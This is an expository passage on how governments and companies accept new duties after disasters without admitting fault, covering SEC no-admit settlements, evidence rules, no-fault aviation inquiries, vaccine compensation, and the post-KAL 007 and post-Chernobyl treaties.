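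The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed many Scandinavian and Finnish tourists in Thailand. Nobody could sensibly blame their governments for the wave, but people could blame them for helping survivors too slowly. In Norway the prime minister and foreign minister admitted errors, and in Finland the prime minister acknowledged shortcomings. Boin and colleagues classed the leaders of both countries as having escaped political harm. Swedish ministers tried clumsily to deflect the blame, and their reputations suffered.

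More than 500 Swedes died, compared with 179 Finns and 84 Norwegians. The Swedish government therefore faced many more grieving families and a harder task, so we can't conclude that candour protected the Norwegians and Finns. But the comparison does show that leaders can admit mistakes in the response without admitting that they caused the disaster. Such admissions lead to reforms of the government's own response, which impose few duties on anyone else. Sweden upgraded its central crisis management, and the Norwegian government proposed a major overhaul of its own.

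An actor can deny fault more easily if it played little part in the emergency. A government that only regulates an industry can sometimes point to both an outside cause and a company that responded badly. But a company whose own plant is burning has to manage the crisis, and people may blame it mainly for how it does so.

### Why change anything if the cause was outside?

An event can supply both an outside cause and a reason to change if the cause was not the government's or firm's fault but is likely to recur, and if a rule can control the cause or limit the harm it does. An outside cause by itself seems to weaken the case for a new rule, because a company that did nothing wrong can reasonably ask why it should do anything differently. A company that opposes the rule will certainly make that argument.

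If the actor was plainly at fault, it may still accept a rule, but it will be making amends, and people will treat its acceptance as a confession. If the cause was a freak event, there is little reason to guard against it. After a meteorite destroys a warehouse, an insurance payment makes sense, but a law about warehouse roofs does not. If the cause is likely to recur but no rule would help, a government can offer relief and sympathy but has nothing useful to require.

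A rule can reduce the harm from an event without removing its cause. Seals on painkiller bottles and building codes both do this, although a seal does not stop a poisoner from wanting to kill strangers and a code does not make earthquakes less frequent. So a government or firm can say that it had no control over the cause and, in the same statement, support a rule that reduces the harm.

A government or firm can blame an outside cause for the first event and still have a reason to change before the next one. Once an event has happened, everybody knows that it can happen again, so a government or firm that does nothing will find it very hard to call a second one unforeseeable.

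Competition can have a similar effect. An airline that buys an expensive safety device when its rivals don't may lose passengers to cheaper tickets. Its managers can say that the market, rather than their own negligence, kept them from acting alone, and that a rule requiring every airline to buy the device would remove the disadvantage. This convinces people only if the precaution was really too expensive for one company, which is doubtful for something like watertight doors at a nuclear plant.

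There is a tension, though, between having an outside cause and having a reason to change. The better the new rule works and the less it costs, the worse the old practice looks. An actor can try to avoid blame by stressing how extraordinary the event was, but if such an event happens only once in a thousand years, the rule begins to look unnecessary.

The most useful outside cause is therefore one that few people expected before the event but that now seems likely to recur. A criminal who discovers a new method fits well, because others can copy it. A new technology can fit too, if its first failure reveals a flaw present in every unit. A rare natural disaster fits less well unless other places face the same hazard, since people may think the danger has passed.

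### A simple model of acceptance

An inequality can bring these considerations together. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature on crises. An actor accepts a binding constraint when

$$S + P > C + qL$$

Here S is the value the actor places on the safety benefit, and P is the harm it would suffer by refusing, such as lost customers, lost votes or the risk of a harsher law later. C is the cost of complying. L is the actor's loss if a court, a regulator or the public holds it at fault for what has already happened, and q is the *added* chance of that loss from accepting the rule. If the actor is equally likely to be held at fault whether it accepts or refuses, q is zero, however guilty it may be.

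Let S be 10, C be 20 and L be 100, in any common unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Situation | P | q | S + P | C + qL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure, and acceptance looks like a confession | 25 | 0.20 | 35 | 40 | Refuses |
| Strong pressure, and people accept an outside cause | 25 | 0.05 | 35 | 25 | Accepts |
| The outside cause has also removed the pressure | 8 | 0.05 | 18 | 25 | Refuses |

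In the first situation, the benefit and the pressure together exceed the burden of complying by 15, but accepting the rule could make the actor look guilty. That risk adds an expected loss of 20, so the actor refuses. In the second, the rule's benefit and burden are unchanged, but the outside cause reduces the expected loss to 5, so the actor accepts.

The third actor has the same excuse, but people believe it so completely that they no longer demand anything of the actor. The excuse lowers its expected blame by 15 but lowers the pressure on it by 17, so it is further from accepting the rule than the actor with no excuse. In general, an outside cause makes acceptance more likely only if it reduces expected blame (qL) by more than it reduces pressure (P). With the numbers above and q at 0.05, the pressure has to stay above 15.

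Real cases can resemble the third situation. In 1975 the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, seized its country's embassy in Stockholm and killed two diplomats. According to Boin and colleagues, no Swedish leader suffered for it and policy did not change immediately. Perhaps people blamed the attackers so completely that they asked little of the government. Their chapter doesn't establish this, and crises often fail to bring reform anyway, so the lack of change may need no special explanation.

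Whether pressure continues after an excuse probably depends on whether people are angry or afraid. A convincing outside cause will remove much of their anger at the actor, but it may not remove their fear that the harm will happen again. Learning that the culprit is a stranger who is still free could frighten them more. Johnson & Johnson's customers were afraid rather than angry, so P remained high while q stayed close to zero.

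The model treats an organisation as one person, but the people who decide for it may have different interests. A chief executive may lose her job over a rule that would benefit the company's shareholders, and a minister may retire before the next disaster makes refusal damaging. Each would put different numbers into the inequality. We also cannot measure q directly, because we never see the same actor both accept and refuse the same rule after the same event. But lawyers and legislators can change q. Barring courts from treating a new precaution as proof of earlier negligence gives the actor less to fear from accepting one, without reducing the public's fear of the next disaster.

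## Which legal instruments impose duties without a finding of fault?

Several legal instruments let a firm take on a duty, or help pay for a harm, before anyone has established that it did wrong. In a settlement, the firm and an enforcement agency agree on payments and future conduct and leave the accusation undecided. Rules of evidence limit what a jury may infer from a safeguard added after an accident. Accident investigators look for causes without assigning liability, and some compensation schemes pay injured people without requiring proof of negligence. These instruments vary considerably in how much the firm has to concede and how strong the duty is.

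### Settling with the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, settles many of its cases. In a typical court case, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the defendant signs a contract called a consent. The agency then asks a judge to issue a consent judgment, or consent decree, with the same terms. A defendant who later breaks those terms risks punishment for contempt of court. The agency gets a quick and certain result but gives up the chance to prove its accusations.

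Before 1972 a defendant could accept an SEC sanction and then deny any wrongdoing, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* recounts. The SEC ended this with a policy that became 17 CFR 202.5(e). The agency did not want people to think it had punished conduct that never happened, so it refused to settle with anyone who kept denying the allegations. It also treated a refusal to admit the allegations as a denial unless the defendant said it did not deny them either, which is the origin of the phrase "without admitting or denying".

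For about fifty years, defendants could settle with the SEC without admitting fault, but they had to promise never to deny the allegations in public, even indirectly. *Unsettling Silence* (Peirce, 2024) reproduces the standard wording, which covered any statement "creating the impression that the complaint is without factual basis". Defendants could still contest the facts in testimony and in lawsuits to which the SEC was not a party.

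Some critics complained that the policy let companies treat the fine as a cost of doing business and never admit wrongdoing (Rosenfeld 2023). In 2012 the SEC began requiring admissions from defendants who had pleaded guilty to similar facts in a criminal case, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Verity Winship on Denials and Admissions in SEC Civil Enforcement*. In June 2013 its chair, Mary Jo White, told staff to seek more admissions. In her memorandum, quoted in *Admissions of Guilt to the SEC under Chair Jay Clayton*, she accepted that this might sometimes prevent "a prompt resolution". The change was modest in practice. In *Admitting Wrongdoing to the SEC*, Winship and Robbennolt counted fewer than 100 settlements with admissions in the fiscal years 2011 to 2017, even on a generous definition.

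Other critics objected to the compulsory silence. In January 2024, the SEC rejected a petition to change the rule, and its secretary wrote in a letter that the agency lost its chance to present evidence when it settled. In a passage quoted by Axios' *SEC's so-called "gag rule" draws dissent from commissioner* (2024), she wrote that if the defendant then denied everything, the agency should be able to ask a court to let it test the denial. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who dissented, replied that the agency was saving itself an expensive trial and also getting the defendant's permanent silence, which no trial could give it.

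On May 18, 2026, the SEC repealed its no-deny rule. Its only remedy when a defendant broke the promise was to reopen the settlement, and it knew of no case in which it had tried to do so. It also noted that most federal agencies have no such rule, and that public statements are hard to tell from private ones on social media. The SEC will not enforce earlier defendants' promises. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, dropped its own version in June, according to Orrick's *CFTC rescinds 'no-deny' policy for enforcement settlements* (2026). The Supreme Court then declined to hear a constitutional challenge to the repealed SEC policy, as Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'* reported.

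A company can therefore now accept duties that a federal court will enforce and, on the same day, tell the public that the accusation was false. *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak* (Neily, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes many former defendants as eager to tell their stories. Companies facing other lawsuits will probably be more careful. The National Law Review advises them to check every public statement for accuracy, because opposing lawyers may use it to cross-examine them. The SEC can still ask for admissions, and Bloomberg Government mentions a concern that it might demand tougher terms if it cannot prevent denials.

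### The Citigroup dispute

In October 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a billion-dollar fund built on mortgage-backed securities. The bank had told them that an independent adviser chose the assets. According to the complaint, Citigroup had many of them included because it expected them to lose value, then bet against them. It made about $160 million, while the investors lost more than $700 million.

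The SEC filed a settlement on the same day. Citigroup would give up its profit plus $30 million in interest, pay a $95 million penalty, and take internal measures for three years to prevent a recurrence. Citigroup neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, refused to approve the SEC settlement. Rakoff (2011) reasoned that private parties can settle without agreeing on the facts because the plaintiff only has to drop the case. The SEC, however, wanted the court to back the agreement with its power to punish contempt. He thought a judge should not do that without facts that had been admitted or proved, and he wrote that an allegation neither admitted nor denied is only an allegation.

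He also thought the deal hurt the investors in two ways. The SEC had charged Citigroup only with negligence, and private investors cannot sue for negligence under the securities laws. If they sued for fraud, they would have to prove everything themselves, because Citigroup had conceded nothing they could use. He called the penalty "pocket change" for such a large bank. He saw little value in the order not to break the law again, because the SEC had not tried to enforce such an order against a financial institution for at least ten years.

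Rakoff compared the Citigroup case with one that Goldman Sachs had settled the year before. Goldman acknowledged that "it was a mistake" to leave a hedge fund's role out of its marketing materials, and paid a penalty of $535 million, about 36 times its $15 million profit. Citigroup's penalty was about three-fifths of its profit. The SEC said the penalties differed because it had charged Goldman with a more serious kind of violation, an explanation Rakoff found circular. Goldman conceded only that its materials were incomplete, not that it had committed fraud.

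In June 2014 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit overturned Rakoff's ruling. Goodwin's *Second Circuit Chooses Pragmatism* (2014) quotes the court's opinion: "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism." The court held that a judge should mainly check that the decree is lawful and clear, that it resolves the claims, and that it did not result from collusion or corruption. If the decree includes an order about future conduct, the judge must also ask whether the order would harm the public interest, but should defer heavily to the SEC on that question. The judge cannot require the SEC to prove its allegations.

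Rakoff (2014) approved the settlement in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* that August, but warned that such agreements would now receive "no meaningful oversight whatsoever". The appeals court had reminded the SEC that it could avoid the courts altogether by using its own administrative proceedings.

The appeals court probably had the better legal argument, since Citigroup had agreed to the terms and could have refused them. The SEC might also have lost at trial. In 2012 a jury cleared Brian Stoker, a Citigroup employee whom the agency had accused over the same fund, although the jurors added a note urging the SEC to keep investigating the financial industry. But Rakoff was right that the public would not learn from the settlement whether the accusations were true.

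A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc*, proposed a compromise. Judges would compare the penalty and any admission with what the defendant gained and investors lost, allowing for the SEC's chance of winning at trial. They would reject a settlement only if it looked badly out of proportion. This would block some of the worst settlements, but it would not establish what had happened.

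### Deferred prosecution agreements

A company usually concedes much more in a deferred prosecution agreement, which settles a criminal case. US prosecutors file a charge and agree not to pursue it for a period, often three years. In return, the company pays a penalty, cooperates and improves its controls, sometimes under an outside monitor. It normally accepts responsibility for what its employees did, confirms that an attached statement of facts is true, and promises not to contradict the statement in public. Boeing signed such an agreement in 2021.

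If the company complies with a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors drop the charge and it has no conviction. If they decide that it has broken the agreement, they can resume the prosecution and use the statement of facts against it. American judges have little say. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a judge could not reject such an agreement for being too lenient. British judges have more power, because they must find the terms fair, reasonable and proportionate. A British statement of facts may include admissions but does not have to.

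A company may accept these terms because it could lose government contracts or a licence if convicted. It admits what happened but avoids a formal verdict of guilt. Its lawyers negotiate the wording of the admission, and if the statement confines the misconduct to a few employees, the company can still blame rogue individuals.

### Adding a safeguard the day after an accident

Suppose an automatic gate at a warehouse closes on a delivery driver on Monday and breaks his arm. On Tuesday the company that runs the warehouse fits a $2,000 sensor that stops the gate when something is in the way. The driver, who works for another firm, sues for negligence. His lawyer wants to tell the jury that the company solved the problem in one day for $2,000.

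If someone takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties in US federal court from using that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The judge may still let the jury hear about the measure for another purpose.

| What happens at the trial | Can the jury hear about Tuesday's sensor? |
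|---|---|
| The driver's lawyer argues that fitting it shows the company had been careless | No |
| The company argues that no sensor would have worked on that gate | Yes, to show that one was feasible |
| The company argues that its landlord controlled the gate | Yes, to show that the company controlled it |
| The company accepts that a sensor was feasible and that it controlled the gate | No, because neither point is in dispute |
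| A manager testifies that nobody could have made the gate safer | Perhaps, to contradict him, though judges tend to allow this sparingly |

The driver can still win. His lawyer may call an engineer to testify that such sensors were cheap and common before Monday. Rule 407 would not exclude a memo from the previous month that recommended buying one, because the rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Many courts also admit a company's own accident report, reasoning that an analysis is not a safety measure.

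The protection therefore depends partly on how the company defends itself. If it merely refuses to admit fault, it will probably keep evidence of the sensor out of the trial, but insisting that nobody could have prevented the accident gives the other side a reason to introduce that evidence.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. First, a careful company may simply have learned from the accident. The committee quoted an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Second, companies should not have to fear that a repair will count against them in court. The second reason is more doubtful, because a company that leaves a dangerous gate alone risks a worse lawsuit after the next accident, so it might well fit the sensor anyway.

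In *O'Dell v. Hercules* (1990), a federal appeals court recognised an exception to the rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault. The exception covers measures that a government authority requires, because a company does not need encouragement to make a repair it is required to make. In courts that follow this view, a company that installs a sensor voluntarily gets more protection than one that installs one under a binding order. However, a jury has less reason to treat compliance with an order as an admission of fault.

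Rule 408 protects settlement offers in a similar way. If the warehouse company disputes the claim and offers the driver $40,000 on Wednesday, he can't use the offer, or what the company said while negotiating, to prove that it was liable or how much it owed. A court may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased. In a later criminal trial, it may also admit what people told a regulator during settlement talks. The rule applies only once a claim is in dispute, so if the manager runs out on Monday and tells the driver that it was all the company's fault, the jury can hear that.

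These rules make it less risky, mainly in court, for a company to install a safeguard or settle, but they create no duty to install anything. State courts have their own versions. Identical rules in Japan would have eased only one of TEPCO's fears.

### Aviation investigations without blame

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, covers accident investigation. Governments that follow the annex agree to investigate crashes in order to prevent others. Under the annex, it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The country where the accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Courts and prosecutors may still try to hold somebody responsible, but they should do so separately from the investigation.

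In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to supply engineers, who know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The board then publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. Under federal law (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)), nobody may use any part of the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

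Families can still sue despite the ban, and the board's regulations let their lawyers use its investigators' factual reports, which leave out the board's conclusions on the cause. The lawyers have to prove fault with their own experts. The statute also does not cover criminal trials. Newspapers will still report the probable cause on the day it comes out, and most readers will take it as a verdict.

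The NTSB can only make recommendations. If it finds that a valve froze, it can recommend that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require a heater for it. The FAA must reply within 90 days, but it may refuse. If it agrees, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. The directive applies to every aircraft of that type, including those of airlines that have never had an accident, so an airline can comply without conceding anything about its own conduct. The arrangement depends, though, on the regulator being willing to act on the investigators' findings.

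### Compensating vaccine injuries

Congress took a different approach in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Parents had been suing manufacturers over injuries they attributed to the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The vaccine may not have caused some of the feared injuries, but children needed it either way.

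Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, an injured person must first bring a claim against the government rather than the manufacturer. Federal court officials called special masters decide the claim. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant must prove causation, but no claimant has to prove negligence or a defect. Compensation is funded by an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, and the Act limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000.

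An award therefore involves no finding that the manufacturer did wrong, and it may not mean that the vaccine caused the injury. The federal agency that runs the programme reports that about 60 percent of awards have come from negotiated settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine was the cause.

The manufacturers got substantial protection in exchange for a tax that they can pass on to buyers. Claimants may reject the programme's decision and sue, but the Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot argue that a safer design was available. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The majority thought that regulators and the Act's provisions for research and monitoring would do enough. Any no-fault scheme carries this risk, because paying the injured does not by itself make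 the product safer. The Act does impose some safety duties, but several of the most direct ones fall on doctors, who must give patients information, keep records and report certain reactions.

### Do settlements without admission change conduct?

There is little evidence on whether settlements without admission prevent repeat violations, and some of it is discouraging. In 2011 Edward Wyatt of the New York Times found at least 51 cases over 15 years in which, according to the SEC, Wall Street firms broke antifraud laws they had promised never to break again. The firms made many of those promises in settlements without admitting fault. But large banks do a lot of business under close supervision, so they might have reoffended after any kind of settlement.

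Admissions have not prevented repeat offences either. Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, said in 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wyatt's because the offences and counting methods differ. A fair test would compare similar companies that did and didn't have to admit wrongdoing, but this would be difficult because the SEC has demanded so few admissions, and in such unusual cases.

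Police departments provide some of the better evidence on whether duties work without an admission of fault. American cities often deny breaking the law but sign consent decrees that require changes to policing. In a 2020 study, Li Sian Goh found that federal investigations alone had no clear effect on police killings, but that decrees with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29 percent fewer killings. Other changes in those cities may explain some of the difference, and the finding may not apply to banks. Still, it suggests that a duty can work without an admission if somebody checks compliance.

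There are reasons to require admissions besides deterrence. When a company makes an admission, the public learns what happened, and victims may find it easier to recover their losses. It is also harder for the company to dismiss the settlement as something it accepted to stay on good terms with its regulator. Even an agency that rarely insists on an admission can benefit from being willing to, because it can offer to drop the demand in return for better terms.

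The main objection to requiring admissions is that companies would settle less often. An admission to the SEC could expose a company to private claims far larger than the penalty, so it would have more reason to fight the case. The agency would then bring fewer cases, wait longer for reforms and lose some of its trials. The people who most need the money would wait longer too. A defendant that cannot afford a trial might also admit to something it did not do.

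The stronger argument seems to be for requiring admissions in only some cases, which is roughly what White attempted in 2013. Admissions are needed most where nobody else will establish the facts. After an air crash, investigators publish a detailed account of the cause, so the public can learn what went wrong even if the airline admits nothing. Financial cases often have no such investigation, so if the defendant admits nothing, a legislator who wants to write a better rule may have only the agency's untested accusations to work from.

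## How have governments accepted international rules after disasters they blamed on others?

A court can order a company to act against its wishes, but international courts rarely have that power over a government, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. After a disaster, other countries may therefore need the agreement of the government they blame. The Soviet Union gave such agreement after two disasters in the 1980s. In 1983 one of its fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, which it called a spy plane. In 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and Soviet officials mostly blamed the people running it.

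### Flight 007 and the claim of a spy flight

On September 1, 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed about 500 kilometres off its route from Anchorage to Seoul and flew over the Soviet Union's Kamchatka Peninsula. A Soviet fighter later shot it down with a missile near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board.

The Soviet government maintained that the airliner had deliberately entered Soviet airspace to spy on military installations and that the crew had ignored repeated attempts to contact them. *Aerial Intrusions by Civil and Military Aircraft in Time of Peace* quotes the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, justifying the attack by declaring that Soviet borders "are sacred".

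The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, investigated, but the Soviet Union would not let its team in and did not hand over the flight recorders. The investigators found no sign that the crew had left the route on purpose or knew that it was off course. ICAO resumed the inquiry in December 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and Russia had offered its recordings (Augustin, 1998, *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders*). The recordings indicated that the crew had made an ordinary mistake. Minutes after take-off, the aircraft settled on a constant compass heading, and for more than five hours the crew failed to notice that it was not following the planned route.

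The Soviet account had some basis, though. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying near Kamchatka, and ICAO concluded that Soviet commanders mistook the airliner for it. They were running out of time before the airliner left their airspace, and they ordered it shot down without making every effort to identify it, although some of them apparently had doubts. Their government then presented this mistake as an American plot.

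### How the Soviet Union came to accept a ban

The idea of banning attacks on airliners was ten years old by then. In 1973, after Israeli fighters brought down a Libyan airliner, France, Britain and Switzerland proposed adding a ban to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Nobody voted against it, but it got 65 votes and needed 67. The Soviet Union and the United States abstained, according to Matraja's 1985 report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*.

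France revived the proposal two weeks after the loss of flight 007. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia refused to join the ICAO council's consensus in favour of considering it, and in October they voted against calling an assembly of all member states to discuss it. When the assembly was going to meet anyway, the Soviet Union circulated a resolution in December asking the council to take no position because it lacked facts. Matraja reported that developing countries showed little interest in this, and that Soviet diplomats then concentrated on changing the text.

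By the time the assembly opened in Montreal in April 1984, several governments had submitted drafts. Augustin's thesis describes them in detail.

| Draft | Limit on force | What it offered a state protecting its airspace |
|---|---|---|
| France and Austria | No force against civil aircraft, except as the UN Charter allows | A right to order intruders to land |
| United States | No force against civil aviation, except as the UN Charter allows | A right to order intruders to land |
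| South Korea | No force against civil aircraft; a violator could lose its vote or its membership | A right to order intruders to land, without endangering them |
| Soviet Union | No weapons against civil intruders, but no reduction in a state's right to protect its sovereignty and security | A right to order intruders to land, and a duty on other states to keep their aircraft out |
| Final text | No weapons against civil aircraft in flight; rights under the UN Charter unchanged | A right to order intruders to land, and a duty on other states to make their aircraft obey and to prohibit deliberate misuse |

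The duty to prohibit misuse was the hardest part to agree on. Poland, a Soviet ally, wanted states to prevent their aircraft from violating foreign airspace and to correct accidental deviations. The British delegation objected that airliners still often went off course despite enormous spending on radar and air traffic control, and that no equipment could guarantee they would stay on course. Augustin suspected that such objections also reflected a worry that a state that shot down a lost airliner could excuse itself by accusing the airliner's home country of failing to stop the intrusion.

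Ghana proposed a compromise that required states to prohibit only the *deliberate* use of civil aircraft for purposes contrary to the convention, so a crew's navigation error would not put its government in breach. Poland withdrew its version, and by Matraja's account the Soviet delegation finally agreed on May 10, once it had obtained this clause. The 107 delegations adopted the new Article 3 bis by acclamation that evening. A Reuters reporter noted in Press' *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* (1984) that even the Soviet delegates joined the applause, and that the assembly had barely discussed flight 007 in three weeks.

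In a statement two days later, the Soviet news agency TASS emphasised only the clause on misuse. TASS added that the promise not to use force did not affect how states exercised their sovereignty.

Pressure explains why the Soviet Union stopped trying to block the amendment, since it was losing every vote. Pressure explains the final agreement less well, because the amendment would not bind a government that refused to ratify it. The Soviet Union could have stayed out, with some damage to its diplomatic relations. The spy story gave it a reason to ask for a clause in return, and a way to present the result at home as protection against the spying it alleged. The negotiating record does not show whether Soviet leaders would have refused without that clause, but their delegates behaved as though it mattered.

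### What Article 3 bis left unsaid

ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) does not mention flight 007. The preamble warns that the abuse of civil aviation can threaten security, which suited the Soviet Union, and records a desire to "reaffirm the principle of non-use of weapons", which suited its critics.

The operative sentence is less neutral than it looks because it presents the ban as an existing rule. The French and Austrian draft said that each state "undertakes" to refrain from force, but in the final version the parties "recognize" that every state "must refrain" from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The drafters chose "recognize" because most of them believed the ban was already part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. If they were right, the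 ban already applied to the Soviet Union in September 1983.

Soviet diplomats could accept a rule against shooting at genuine airliners and still maintain that they had not done so, because they did not regard flight 007 as an innocent civil flight. Blaming others for the disaster therefore made it easier for them to sign a text that might otherwise have amounted to a condemnation of them.

The text also leaves rights under the UN Charter unchanged. Several delegations wanted it to name Article 51, which permits self-defence against an armed attack. The Soviet delegation objected that this would allow too little, because a spy flight is not an armed attack. The final version refers only to the Charter as a whole, so it did not settle the argument about self-defence.

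ICAO had dealt with blame separately in March 1984, when its council condemned the attack by 20 votes to 2, with nine abstentions, and deplored the Soviet refusal to cooperate. NZPA-AP's *Moscow given 'harshest' rebuke* called this the aviation community's strongest criticism yet. In the same resolution, the council urged states to work on the amendment. Governments that wanted a condemnation had one by April, so they didn't need to put another in the treaty.

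### Fourteen years until it took effect

The amendment needed ratification by 102 states and would bind only those that ratified. Matraja warned that ratification could take years. He also doubted that ICAO could punish a violator, because the available penalties, such as suspending a state's vote, were too drastic to use. He expected the amendment's strength to come mainly from the consensus behind it.

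He was right about the delay. According to the list of parties to ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, the Soviet Union ratified it in August 1990, and the article took effect on October 1, 1998. The protocol now has 164 parties.

Governments cited Article 3 bis well before it took effect in 1998. In February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Florida. The UN Security Council responded that states must not use weapons against civil aircraft under international law "as reflected in Article 3 bis", although Cuba had not ratified the article. The Council could do this because, in the article, states "recognize" the rule, which implies that the rule already existed. Cuba cited the article too. It complained that the group had violated its airspace 25 times in 20 months,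 and argued that the clause on deliberate misuse of civil aircraft, which the Soviet Union had wanted, required the United States to stop the flights. Cuba ratified the article in September 1998.

Augustin was more sceptical that Article 3 bis simply codified existing law. He thought the text was ambiguous in places and differed in scope from the customary rule. A state that has not ratified the article can therefore still dispute its exact obligations.

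Even after ratifying the ban, Moscow did not accept fault. According to ICAO's *C-MIN 137/15*, Russia pointed out its ratification in December 1992 while offering its recordings. When ICAO presented its completed findings the following June, the Russian representative still maintained that Soviet forces had been sure the intruder was military and had therefore followed the procedure for military aircraft.

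### A telephone line across the North Pacific

The Soviet Union, the United States and Japan also worked out a more practical arrangement. The American and Japanese controllers responsible for flight 007 hadn't known that it was off course. According to *Japan–United States–Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1986), the three countries agreed in a memorandum that took effect on October 8, 1985, to link their control centres in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, so that controllers could coordinate help for an aircraft in trouble. In November, the centres signed an agreement on how to do this. The line was due to start working on August 15, 1986, according to Press' *Airline hot line* (1986).

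The agreement is compatible with either account of flight 007. A telephone call could have revealed the error if the crew was lost, or at least let Soviet controllers demand an explanation if the flight was a spy mission. All three countries took on work under the agreement, so joining it did not single out the Soviet Union. President Ronald Reagan described it as a way to improve air safety in the region and did not mention the Korean airliner, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

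The evidence of pressure is better here than for Article 3 bis. The United States had suspended flights by Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, in 1981 because of events in Poland, and in 1983 it cancelled Aeroflot's landing rights over flight 007. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* reports that Washington insisted on the safety agreement before it would negotiate those rights. The flights resumed in April 1986. The Soviet Union gave up very little by agreeing to answer a telephone, and it got its American routes back. That is probably enough to explain its decision without the spy story.

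### Chernobyl and the operators' errors

Early on April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The reactor's power surged, and explosions tore it open. Wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until April 28, after workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden had detected radiation and Swedish officials had started asking questions.

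From August 25 to 29, Soviet scientists led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts at the Vienna headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They were much more open than anyone had expected, describing the reactor's weaknesses as well as the night's events. But they attributed the disaster mainly to an extremely improbable series of rule violations by the operators, who had run the reactor at very low power, withdrawn nearly all the control rods that held back the reaction, and switched off safety systems. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) largely accepted this account in its report on the meeting, INSAG-1.

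The operators worked for the Soviet state, but blaming them shifted responsibility away from the institutes that had designed the reactor and the ministries that had approved it. It also helped reassure people about the other reactors of the same type that the country was still running. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test to ten years each in labour camps.

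Even so, the Soviet delegation in Vienna announced changes to those other reactors, including limits on how far operators could withdraw the control rods. The government was correcting the design while still blaming the operators.

### Two conventions in five months

On September 26, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two treaties. People who hope that an AI accident would bring countries together often cite Chernobyl, largely because the treaties came so quickly.

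The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify other countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, as soon as an accident threatens them with a significant release of radioactive material. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply information that helps those countries protect people. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask for help and how others should respond.

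The duties are narrow. The notification treaty gives no figure for a "significant" release, so the country that has the accident first judges whether the release qualifies. An accident that stays within one country's borders does not trigger the duty to notify, and states may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A country asked for assistance must promptly say whether it can help, but it does not have to help. Neither treaty sets safety standards for reactors or requires a country to compensate neighbours it contaminates. States can also opt out of binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, as the Soviet Union and the United States did.

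Governments could agree on the conventions quickly because much of the preparation was complete. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, and its staff included nuclear engineers and lawyers. The Soviet Union was already a member, so it didn't have to join a new body run by its rivals. The notification treaty also needed only three states' consent to take effect, compared with 102 for Article 3 bis, and was in force by the end of October.

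Other governments were putting pressure on Moscow. At their summit in early May, the leaders of the main Western economies criticised its silence about the accident and called for a treaty on reporting accidents. The European Community suspended food imports from much of Eastern Europe. On May 14 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international early warning system in a television address. In the same address he accused Western governments and media of using the accident for an anti-Soviet campaign. The proposal allowed him to appear to lead an effort that others were demanding of him.

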